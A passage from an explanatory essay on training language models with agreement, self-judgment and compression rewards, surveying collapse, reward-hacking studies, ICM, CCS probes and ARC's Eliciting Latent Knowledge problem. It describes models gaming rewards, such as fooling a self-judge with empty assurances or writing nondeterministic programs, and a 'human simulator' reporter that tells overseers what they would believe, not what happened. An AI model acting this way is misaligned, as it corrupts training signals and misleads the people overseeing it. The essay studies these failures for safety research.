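Changing the temperature doesn't help much. Jin and colleagues tried three temperatures, and the model collapsed at all of them. A KL penalty for leaving the original model can help in principle. The penalty in the derivation compares each policy with the one just before it, whereas this one always compares the policy with the original model. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer in the table could rise from 40% to at most 64%, but a correct answer that started at 40% would also stop at 64%. Designers normally use a far smaller $\beta$. At 0.005, the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so the penalty sets no real limit in this simple model. Jin and colleagues found that a penalty of this size slowed the collapse or changed its form, but did not prevent it.

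Another option is to hold the vote once, before training, and keep its result as a fixed target. Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, did this with a model that answers visual questions by generating short videos. They avoided rewarding agreement measured during training because a model can learn to produce outputs that are consistent but wrong. For example, if the task is to colour a described object red, samples that colour nothing agree perfectly.

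In a visual search task, the model had to mark an object, or mark nothing if the object was absent. The untrained model wrongly marked something in over 99% of images without the object, but it chose different places in different samples. Ni and colleagues accepted a mark as the consensus only if 9 of 10 samples put it in nearly the same place. Otherwise they treated the object as absent. Training on these targets raised single-sample accuracy from 48.4% to 99.1%. On mazes, it rose from 59.1% to 95.6%.

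These gains depend on mistakes being scattered, because a mistake that nine of ten samples share becomes a permanent target. Long training can also still collapse when the targets are fixed. When He et al. held one vote on each of 1,024 problems and trained the model towards the results for 1,024 updates, agreement became perfect, but accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero.

Training on very few problems seems safer. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Its KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that a model trained on few problems memorises particular answers without changing how it answers other problems.

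They then chose 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on the two competition tests still improved. The improvement can't have come from correct answers, so the model may have learned something more general, such as presenting a final answer in the expected format.

He and colleagues recommend small datasets for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. This worked on a set of 40 competition problems. But if the test had been the 32 problems from the experiment with wrong majorities, the model would have ended up giving wrong answers to all of them with almost complete agreement. A small dataset protects the model's other abilities, but not its accuracy on the questions it trains on. Jin and colleagues also found that training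 on 279 programming problems only delayed the collapse. Accuracy under the self-certainty reward eventually fell from 16% to 10%.

### Penalising weak consensus

An answer that wins the vote with 3 samples out of 16 is less trustworthy than one that wins with 15. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) use this fact in three ways in *RESTRAIN*. They treat every answer as a possible target and give more weight to those with more votes. If the leading answer has too few votes, they assume all the samples are wrong and make them less probable. They also ask the original model each question several times before training, and reduce the influence of questions on which its answers disagreed.

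The table shows average accuracy in percent on six tests of mathematics and science, after training on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Two of the methods come from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward hacking under majority votes. One keeps only easy questions, on which the vote is clear, and the other uses votes taken before training.

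| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Live majority vote | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Easy questions only | 42.8 | – |
| Majority vote before training | 43.1 | 32.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| Answer key | 51.4 | 39.6 |

RESTRAIN gained much more than the methods from Shafayat and colleagues, which barely improved on the live vote for the Qwen model. Yu and colleagues say it nearly matches training with an answer key. This is true of the Qwen average, but only because of the two tests that include science. On the four mathematics tests, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training with the answer key. It was also well behind on the OctoThinker model. The 140.7% gain they report on one competition is relative to the live vote, and amounts to a rise in accuracy from 2.7% to 6.5%.

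The penalty has a drawback on hard questions. If a model finds the right answer in 2 of 16 samples and no answer has more votes, RESTRAIN may make the right answer less probable along with the wrong ones. The penalty also doesn't protect against a mistake that most samples share. If 14 of 16 samples give the bat's price as a dollar and the ball's as 10 cents, RESTRAIN gives that wrong answer a large weight because the consensus is strong.

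### Exploration bonuses

A designer can also add a bonus for unusual answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how large this bonus must be to prevent collapse. If $N_a$ of $G$ samples give answer $a$, each receives $c\ln(G/N_a)$ on top of the majority-vote reward.

Near collapse, a typical group in which the samples still differ has $G-1$ samples with the leading answer and one with another answer. Their rewards are

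$$1 + c\ln\frac{G}{G-1} \quad\text{for the majority, and}\quad c\ln G \quad\text{for the exception.}$$

The exception earns more if $c\ln(G-1) > 1$, so the bonus resists collapse when

$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}.$$

The threshold is 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64.

The bonus has to be larger if the training program adds it after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of 8 answers with one exception, the standard deviation of the majority-vote reward is 0.33, so the division triples the difference in reward between the majority and the exception. A bonus added afterwards has to be three times as large to make up for this. The same division magnified small prediction rewards in the dark-room experiments. For a policy that hasn't collapsed yet, Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added after the division has to be two to three times as large as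 one added before it.

More generally, they find three regimes as exploration gets stronger. Only collapsed policies are stable when exploration is too weak, and only policies spread over many answers are stable when it is strong enough. In between, the outcome depends on where training starts. They calculate the exact boundaries for a simple case in which each answer's reward is its own probability and exploration pulls all answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, the boundaries are at exploration strengths of 0.10 and 0.28.

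Suppose one of ten answers leads and the other nine share the remaining probability equally. To prevent collapse, the exploration strength has to be above 0.18 if the leader has 20% of the probability, and above 0.27 if it has 40%. A collapse is therefore easier to prevent early than to stop once it is under way. But above 0.28, all ten answers end up equally probable, so in this simple case the model loses any information it had about which one is right.

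Hwang and Hwang tested the rare-answer bonus on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They used groups of 8 and set $c$ to 0.6. Without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 steps. At most 2% had collapsed when the bonus was added before the division, compared with between 62% and 77% when it was added after. The next table gives accuracy in percent.

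| Measure | No bonus | Bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample is correct | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| At least one of 32 samples is correct | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| A separate model picks the correct sample from 32 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but made a single sample much less accurate, so it makes sense only if something else chooses among the answers later. Even then, the benefit is doubtful, because on these problems the same separate model did better when it chose among samples from the untrained model (60.3%) than when it chose among samples from the trained one.

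Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. To overtake a wrong answer, the correct answer would first have to become equally probable. From then on, training would change both probabilities in the same way, so they would stay equal. In the example that began with 40% and 35%, exploration can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but the wrong answer will remain more probable.

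The proof covers one problem at a time and ignores random variation between samples. In a multiple-choice experiment, the model's answers to some collapsed questions later switched, because training on other questions had changed the shared weights. But the reward doesn't make such a switch more likely to land on the correct answer. To favour the correct answer, training needs information that distinguishes it from the others.

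### Adding some outside information

Even a small amount of such information may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After each solution, they asked the same model whether its answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key.

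When training continued long after accuracy had stopped improving, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or many repetitions of the final answer. These tricks made the judge output "Yes" for wrong answers. Using a panel of four different models as judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

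Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy declined slightly but didn't collapse. This is probably because empty assurances don't work on a judge that has been shown the answer, so the model loses reward for them on those prompts and learns to use them less everywhere. It's encouraging that so few labels were enough to prevent collapse, but Rentschler and Roberts tested this on easy arithmetic, where a judge can recognise most mistakes without help. Training might need many more labels in a subject where the judge shares the model's misconceptions.

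When problems are much easier to check than to solve, a model's own judgment may be reliable enough to train on without labels. He and colleagues tested number puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of the model's judgments dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered to over 50% while its solutions kept improving.

Outside information can also come from filtering the questions. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) trained a model that wrote its own Python programs and predicted their output. The more its predictions agreed with one another, the more reward they earned. A filter accepted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to 67%, compared with 71% when the reward used the true outputs. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%.

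Without a filter, rewarding the true outputs didn't prevent collapse either, because the model began to write programs whose output changed from run to run. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters more for stability than the reward. Their filter runs each question twice to check that it has a definite answer, so it can't be used on questions that a computer can't run, such as those about history.

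### Signs to monitor and when to stop

The most direct warning sign is a growing gap between agreement and accuracy. In the unfiltered runs by Pu and colleagues, the gap reached nearly 1.0 within about 200 steps, meaning almost all predictions agreed and almost all were wrong. The gap can also reveal problems that test accuracy doesn't. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap on the training questions increased from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test questions held up. Accuracy on the test closest to the training task collapsed only when the filter let through 40%.

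Measuring the gap requires some labelled questions, but several other signs need no labels. The next table shows these signs in the main experiment by Jin and colleagues, near the start and after 100 steps of training with either confidence rewards or real test cases.

| Sign | Start | Confidence rewards | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer in tokens | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Average uncertainty per token | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
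| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Designers should watch for answers getting either longer or shorter. Jin and colleagues report in the same paper that with 16 samples per problem, three of the four rewards eventually led to answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum. With 8 or 12 samples, the answers became very short instead.

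These signs show that the model's answers are becoming less varied, but only labels can show whether they are right. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, the samples soon agreed almost completely without hurting test accuracy. The samples also agreed almost completely in the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, but the answers were wrong.

A short trial run can indicate how long a particular model will last before it collapses. He and colleagues define the "model collapse step" as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models. The models that lasted longer also gained more from training with an answer key. Their definition requires knowing which rewards are correct, although He and colleagues present the measure as needing no labels. The collapse step also comes far too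 late to serve as a signal to stop training.

A better rule is to save copies of the model regularly, test each on a small sealed audit of labelled questions, and stop when agreement keeps rising over several tests but accuracy doesn't. The audit has to be large enough to detect a decline. When accuracy is near 50%, chance alone can easily shift the score by 7 points with 200 questions, or about 2 points with 2,000. A sharp change in the length or repetition of the model's outputs is a reason to test immediately. After stopping, the designer should go back to the most accurate copy, because 40 steps of labelled training failed to repair some collapsed models.

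## How to combine the two rewards, and which false explanations pass both

Training on agreement alone sharpens whatever the model already prefers. A compression reward could add the missing information if the data come from outside the model, and the simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add them. For an explanation $E$ of data $D$, let $A(E)$ be its agreement, from 0 to 1. This could be how often the system endorses the explanation when someone asks about it in different words. The joint reward is

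$$R(E) = \big[L(D) - L(D \mid E) - L(E)\big] + w\,A(E).$$

The bracketed term is the number of bits the explanation saves under a two-part code. The weight $w$ is also in bits. Agreement can't exceed 1, so $w$ is the largest loss of compression that agreement can make up for.

### Choosing the weight

Suppose the laboratory that tests mushrooms for poison is comparing two rules. The true rule, about gills and spores, takes 60 bits to state and mispredicts 5% of the results because the test is sometimes wrong. The false rule, the old saying that bright mushrooms are poisonous, takes only 20 bits but mispredicts 9.4% of the results. Recording one result takes 1 bit without a rule, 0.286 bits with the true rule and 0.450 bits with the false one.

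For 200 mushrooms, the total is 117 bits with the true rule and 110 with the false one, so the false rule compresses better. For 1,000 mushrooms, the true rule compresses better, with a total of 346 bits compared with 470. The true rule saves 0.163 bits per mushroom, so it makes up for its additional 40 bits after about 245 mushrooms.

Now suppose the system endorses the false rule 95% of the time, because it has read the saying so often, and the true rule only 60% of the time. The table shows the joint reward in bits.

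| Mushrooms | Weight $w$ | True rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 83 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 654 | 530 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 714 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 954 | 1,005 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 2,381 | 2,106 |

With 1,000 mushrooms, the true rule compresses the data by 123 more bits than the false rule, but the false rule scores 0.35 higher on agreement. The false rule therefore gets the higher reward once the agreement weight $w$ exceeds about 350 bits. More data can put the true rule ahead again, but each 100-bit increase in $w$ requires about 214 more mushrooms. A weight that is safe for a large dataset may be far too high for a small one.

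Averaging the code length over the mushrooms removes this protection. The true rule's lead can then never exceed 0.163 bits, so with any weight above 0.47 bits, the false rule gets the higher reward no matter how many mushrooms the laboratory tests.

The choice of data matters as much as the amount. If the laboratory collects only mushrooms on which the two rules are equally accurate, the false rule keeps its 40-bit lead however many it collects. But suppose the false rule makes all the true rule's mistakes and some of its own. The rules then disagree about 4.4% of mushrooms, and at these error rates each of those mushrooms favours the true rule by 3.3 bits. Twelve of them are enough to outweigh the 40 bits. The laboratory can find these mushrooms by comparing the two rules' predictions, without knowing which rule is true, but it still has to test them for poison.

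Both rewards can also favor familiar falsehoods. If a language model's probabilities determine $L(E)$, a falsehood like the one about goldfish memory gets a shorter length because it is familiar, and the system probably also endorses it more consistently for the same reason. Measuring length with a list of rules fixed in advance removes the length advantage but not the consistency advantage.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

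The closest published method is probably Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM looks for labels instead of explanations. It takes a set of statements $x_i$, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and gives each a label $y_i$, usually true or false. It tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

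The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when a language model can predict each label from all the other labelled statements. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as true. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one statement in each pair can be true, so there are four consistent ways to label them. Two of these follow a single pattern, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. Both are equally consistent, and ICM scores the first higher only because the model's existing concept of harmlessness makes it more probable.

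There are too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a statement and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if $U$ rises. To avoid getting stuck with an early mistake, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers $U$, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

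The repair step matters because the formula gives contradictions very little weight. At $\alpha = 50$, the usual starting value, one contradiction counts as much as a drop of 0.02 in log-probability, or about 0.03 bits. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions. Without any consistency check, ICM almost always gave every statement the same label on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses.

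The table shows the accuracy in percent of Llama 3 models that learned from different labels.

| Task | ICM's labels | Human or correct labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

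The Alpaca labels in the middle column came from ordinary annotators, and the other labels were correct. People guessed a blogger's gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that its users could not have taught. Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained on professional human labels, with better results on chat and safety but worse results on mathematics and code.

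A check by Wen and colleagues suggests that ICM's mistakes are not random. They randomly corrupted correct labels until the set had the same accuracy as ICM's labels, and models learned less from the corrupted set than from ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes probably fit that understanding too, which would make them harder to detect by looking for inconsistency.

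ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. It also works poorly on long inputs, because the labelled examples must fit in the model's prompt.

### What the follow-ups found

Later results make ICM's success look less like evidence for coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce it with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, so someone using ICM without an answer key would not know when to stop. They confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them about similar problems.

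Simpler methods did nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correct ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the task clearer to the model. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. But when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained less or nothing and some fell to near chance.

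They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency check uses the correct labels to decide which answers must share a label. For example, it groups London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg when the question asks for Europe's biggest city that doesn't host a national government. These answers contradict one another but must share a label, so a model can easily infer that they are all false. The 90.9% in the table is therefore weaker evidence than the other results.

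In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) connect ICM to compression. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of each answer's log-probability given the answers before it. The negative of this sum is the length of a prequential code for the answers. ICM instead predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

One of their examples shows how the most coherent answers can differ from those chosen by a vote on each question. A model assigns a probability of 0.3 to people putting mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. There are two other sauces for each food, and each of their four combinations gets 0.175. Mustard on burgers then has a total probability of 0.35, so it is more likely than mayonnaise for burgers alone. But mayonnaise on both foods takes 1.74 bits to encode, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips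 takes 2.51, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair.

Such a code compresses the model's own answers, whereas the first part of the joint reward measures compression of outside data, such as the poison tests. Those tests can reveal that a consistent set of answers is wrong, and ICM has no equivalent of them.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a bound, similar to the Occam bound, on how much a set of answers' accuracy on $N$ labelled questions can differ from its accuracy on all questions. If the answers take 200 bits to encode, the difference is at most about 14 percentage points for $N = 10{,}000$, at 95% confidence. For $N = 100$, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Coherence can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting coherent answers without any labels.

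### Why some falsehoods are short and consistent

A pupil who always forgets to carry will add 37 and 48 and get 75. This method is shorter than the correct one because it leaves out a step, and it always gives the same answer to the same sum. It's also right whenever no column adds up to more than 9. If the pupil made random mistakes instead, each would take extra bits to record, and different attempts would disagree. Both rewards therefore penalise random mistakes much more than a single systematic one.

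Krestnikov (2026) tested a similar contrast in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained language models from scratch on texts that solved the same mathematics problems both correctly and incorrectly, then measured how much probability the correct solution received compared with all the errors the texts could contain. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, though smaller models showed no preference on the main set of texts. With errors that followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to differences in length rather than a preference for the false rule, but the models still didn't filter the rule out.

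This fits the idea that training favours whatever compresses well, but doesn't establish it. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test whether compression was the cause, and neither showed that it was.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that maximising coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory. They reply that a false set of answers usually conflicts with what the pretrained model has learned, so it takes more bits to encode. The pupil's method would fail because almost every text about arithmetic contradicts it. The reply is much less convincing for a falsehood that most texts repeat. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to identify the truth.

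Qiu and colleagues have some evidence that lies are hard to keep coherent. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A much smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one alone. But when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another, the honest solutions scored higher. Someone who lies about one problem must avoid stating truths about related problems that would expose the lie. A system that sincerely applies a false rule doesn't face this constraint, so its answers may fit together as well as true ones would.

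### Probes that find the wrong feature

The best-known attempt to find truth through consistency is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced in 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to give each statement a probability of being true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are these probabilities, the training minimises

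$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the loss to 0.01.

This formula does not refer to truth. A probe would have zero loss if it gave "yes" a probability of 1 whenever the question mentions an animal, and "no" a probability of 1 otherwise. For ten questions, 1,024 patterns of confident yes-or-no answers have zero loss, and at most one of them is correct on every question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency requirement. In their experiments, unsupervised probes found a prominent feature other than the model's knowledge. They expect later methods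 to have similar trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

The best reply is that a real probe can't represent every pattern. It can use only features the model already computes, and truth may be one of the most prominent. CCS beat ordinary prompting on average in its original tests. Wen and colleagues add that mutual predictability excludes many patterns that pass a simple consistency check, and ICM clearly outperformed CCS in their comparison. But a pattern such as "whatever conservatives believe" is also highly predictable, so both replies depend on truth being more prominent than competing patterns.

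Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation instead changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The features most prominent to the model seem to mislead the methods most.

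Canavan and colleagues also used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. They did not test ICM, but they included a method that needs less compute and reuses the model's own predictions in a similar way.

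A few easy questions with known answers may help select the right feature. One probe trained only on comparisons of which number is larger could also distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score 0.5. Combining labels from easy questions with CCS sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably.

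### The human simulator

Some false explanations accurately describe what people believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), focuses on this problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. Someone might tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. The AI may be able to predict the theft, and the problem is to train it to report that prediction.

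A second part of the system, the reporter, answers questions using the AI's internal model. The intended reporter is a direct translator, which says the diamond is gone. The alternative is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and says the diamond is still there. Both give the same answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on a list of correct answers gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes. If the list contains people's mistakes, training favours the human simulator.

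ARC considers penalising complex reporters, but the simulator may be simpler than the direct translator. The translator has to connect the AI's internal model with human concepts, so it may need a longer description as that model becomes more sophisticated. The simulator needs only a model of human beliefs. Suppose the translator takes 40,000 more bits to describe and saves 10 bits each time it is right where a person would be wrong. The compression reward would then favour the translator only if the designer had more than 4,000 cases in which the cameras fooled people and someone later discovered the truth.

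Consistency checks, which ARC also discusses, could expose a simulator that reproduces people's contradictory beliefs. But the simulator could pass these checks by imitating a more careful person who has removed the contradictions and would still be wrong about the stolen diamond.

ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, the opposite of rewarding agreement. The rationale is that a simulator gives the same answer for all situations that look alike on camera, while a translator distinguishes between them. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses details of the AI's internal state as a random seed to pick any situation consistent with the camera images. Its answers can vary as much as the designer likes without becoming more truthful.

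The best defense of the joint reward is to have the system compress later measurements instead of people's opinions. If the diamond has been stolen and someone eventually opens the vault, the simulator will wrongly predict that they find a diamond, and encoding what they actually find will take many extra bits. This protects against any deception that leaves a trace in the data. It doesn't help if the thief leaves a convincing fake that nobody ever examines. In that case the AI may fully understand what happened, but the reward still fails to produce a true explanation.

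The same problem arises whenever the data are documents. A theory that is popular among the writers can save many bits by predicting what they write, even if it is wrong about the events they describe.

### Theories that seem to explain everything

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) argues that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated enough. Someone who gives a false belief system an exaggerated feeling of clarity can therefore get people to stop before they find its flaws. Real understanding makes it easier to classify things, see connections and produce explanations, so a manipulator tries to provide the same ease. This is easier for the manipulator than for an honest theorist, whose system has to be accurate. In a conspiracy theory, one of Nguyen's main examples, a believer can explain almost any event as the work of the conspirators and missing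 evidence as a cover-up.

Code length is harder to satisfy than a feeling of clarity, even for a theory that seems to fit the joint reward because its few assumptions connect many facts and don't contradict one another. The theory has to assign probabilities before the events happen. If it can explain an official's resignation and refusal to resign equally well, it has to give each a probability of one half. Over 100 such events, it saves no bits on the events and takes, say, 30 bits to state. This is the best reply to Nguyen's argument, and it works against any theory whose explanatory power comes from explaining events afterwards.

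Rewarding agreement as well weakens the reply. Suppose the system endorses the conspiracy theory every time, but endorses a true explanation, which saves 20 bits, only half the time. The conspiracy theory gets the higher reward once $w$ exceeds 100 bits. A designer can prevent this by rewarding agreement only for explanations that save bits on new data. This excludes empty theories, but the rule about bright mushrooms still passes, saving 530 bits.

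Believers can also make a conspiracy theory save bits by collecting only the coincidences that fit it, just as an agent can inflate its compression progress by choosing its own data. A sealed audit prevents this too, as long as it includes events believers would consider irrelevant.

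## How to test whether the trained system understands

A sealed audit can show that an explanation predicts new data, but a memorised formula can predict new data too. To distinguish understanding from memorisation, a designer has to test the other abilities that count as understanding, with questions that played no part in the reward. The table lists the six steps in order.

| Step | What a pass rules out | What can still pass |
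|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the explanation | Stories adjusted after the result | Anything fixed in advance, true or false |
| 2. Score it on unseen data | Lookup tables and lucky fits | A memorised formula |
| 3. Change the conditions and ask what would follow | Formulas tied to the original conditions | Rote answers to well-known questions |
| 4. Move the system to a related task | Skills that work only on the first task | A system that learned the second task separately |
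| 5. Check that the system applies the concepts it defines | Recited definitions | Correct use that owes nothing to the stated explanation |
| 6. Give the explanation to a separate reader and count the bits saved | Explanations that are no use to anyone else | A private code, if the reader trained with the explainer |

Freezing means saving the exact text, program or weights, along with the method of counting bits, before anyone looks at the test data. After that, the system is not trained further and cannot reword its explanation.

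A language model may also answer from knowledge that its explanation leaves out. It could explain falling as a desire to reach the ground and still correctly calculate that a dropped object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds, because it was trained on many physics problems. The designer should score the system's own answers separately from the predictions that a frozen reader derives from the explanation alone. If only the system's own answers score well, the system may have learned the subject, but its explanation doesn't contain what it learned.

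### Does better compression go with greater ability?

Code length on unseen data can also be used to compare whole models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the use of text compression as a test of intelligence back to 1999, and mentions the 2006 Hutter Prize, a contest to compress Wikipedia. In 2023, *Language Modeling Is Compression* applied the idea to modern models by turning their token probabilities into code lengths.

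A year later, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' benchmark scores with the number of bits per character they need to compress text. It found a nearly linear relationship, which it calls "a universal principle". A correlation of −1 would mean scores fall in a straight line as bits per character rise. The correlation was −0.951 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and −0.881 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On individual coding tests it was between −0.9 and −1. On MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, it was −0.890 with general web text and −0.930 with textbooks, so the choice of text makes some difference.

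Later work has questioned or extended this claim. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier studies treated program code as a kind of natural language, although it has strict rules and no ambiguity. Qin and Zhang measured code length in bits for systems that combine a model with tools, such as a document search or the rules of chess. Adding these tools reduced code length in all five settings. They point out that two systems can both fail nearly every attempt at a hard task but differ a lot in code length, so code length can reveal progress that success rates miss. They describe their experiments as small and exploratory.

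These correlations are strong, but they don't show what happens when training rewards a system for compression. Larger and better-trained models compress better and also answer better, so size and training may explain much of the pattern. If so, rewarding compression might not improve a system's answers.

A defender could reply that the models all became capable by being trained to predict text, which is the same as being trained to compress it. This is a good argument for ordinary training on large amounts of outside text, but a much weaker one for rewarding explanations, because a system that chooses its own outputs can find ways to increase its compression reward that none of the compared models used.

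The earlier example with outputs A, B and C shows that optimising a reward can lower true quality even when the two are strongly correlated at the start. The correlation at the starting probabilities is 0.88, about as strong as the HellaSwag result, because output C is too rare to affect it much. Strong enough optimisation still nearly halves average quality.

The benchmarks also score answers, so the correlation is with ability, not with what produces it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) compares the compression achieved by the astronomer Tycho Brahe with that of a stenographer. Both respond to some structure, but they let someone predict different things. The paper defends a close link between compression and understanding, but concludes that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood".

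### Changing the conditions

In the third step, the designer changes something that stayed constant in the data, for example by asking how a ball would fall on the Moon when the system learned from balls dropped on Earth. For some questions the right answer should be that nothing changes. Otherwise a system could do well by always predicting a change.

The designer can score the system in bits by asking it for probabilities. Suppose there are 30 questions, each asking whether a fall would take more time, less time or the same time. Giving the three answers equal probability takes $30\log_2 3$, or 47.5 bits. A system that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 takes only 4.6 bits. A system that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.05 takes 130 bits, much worse than guessing, so the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

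A language model may answer questions about the Moon by reproducing textbook material. The designer can test understanding more reliably with invented conditions, such as a simulated world in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Running the simulation gives the correct answers, which no textbook contains.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's laws explain why the orbits are ellipses and also apply to other problems, such as calculating forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits could also get from those predictions to Newton's laws.

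They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. This is an excellent result by the standard of the second step.

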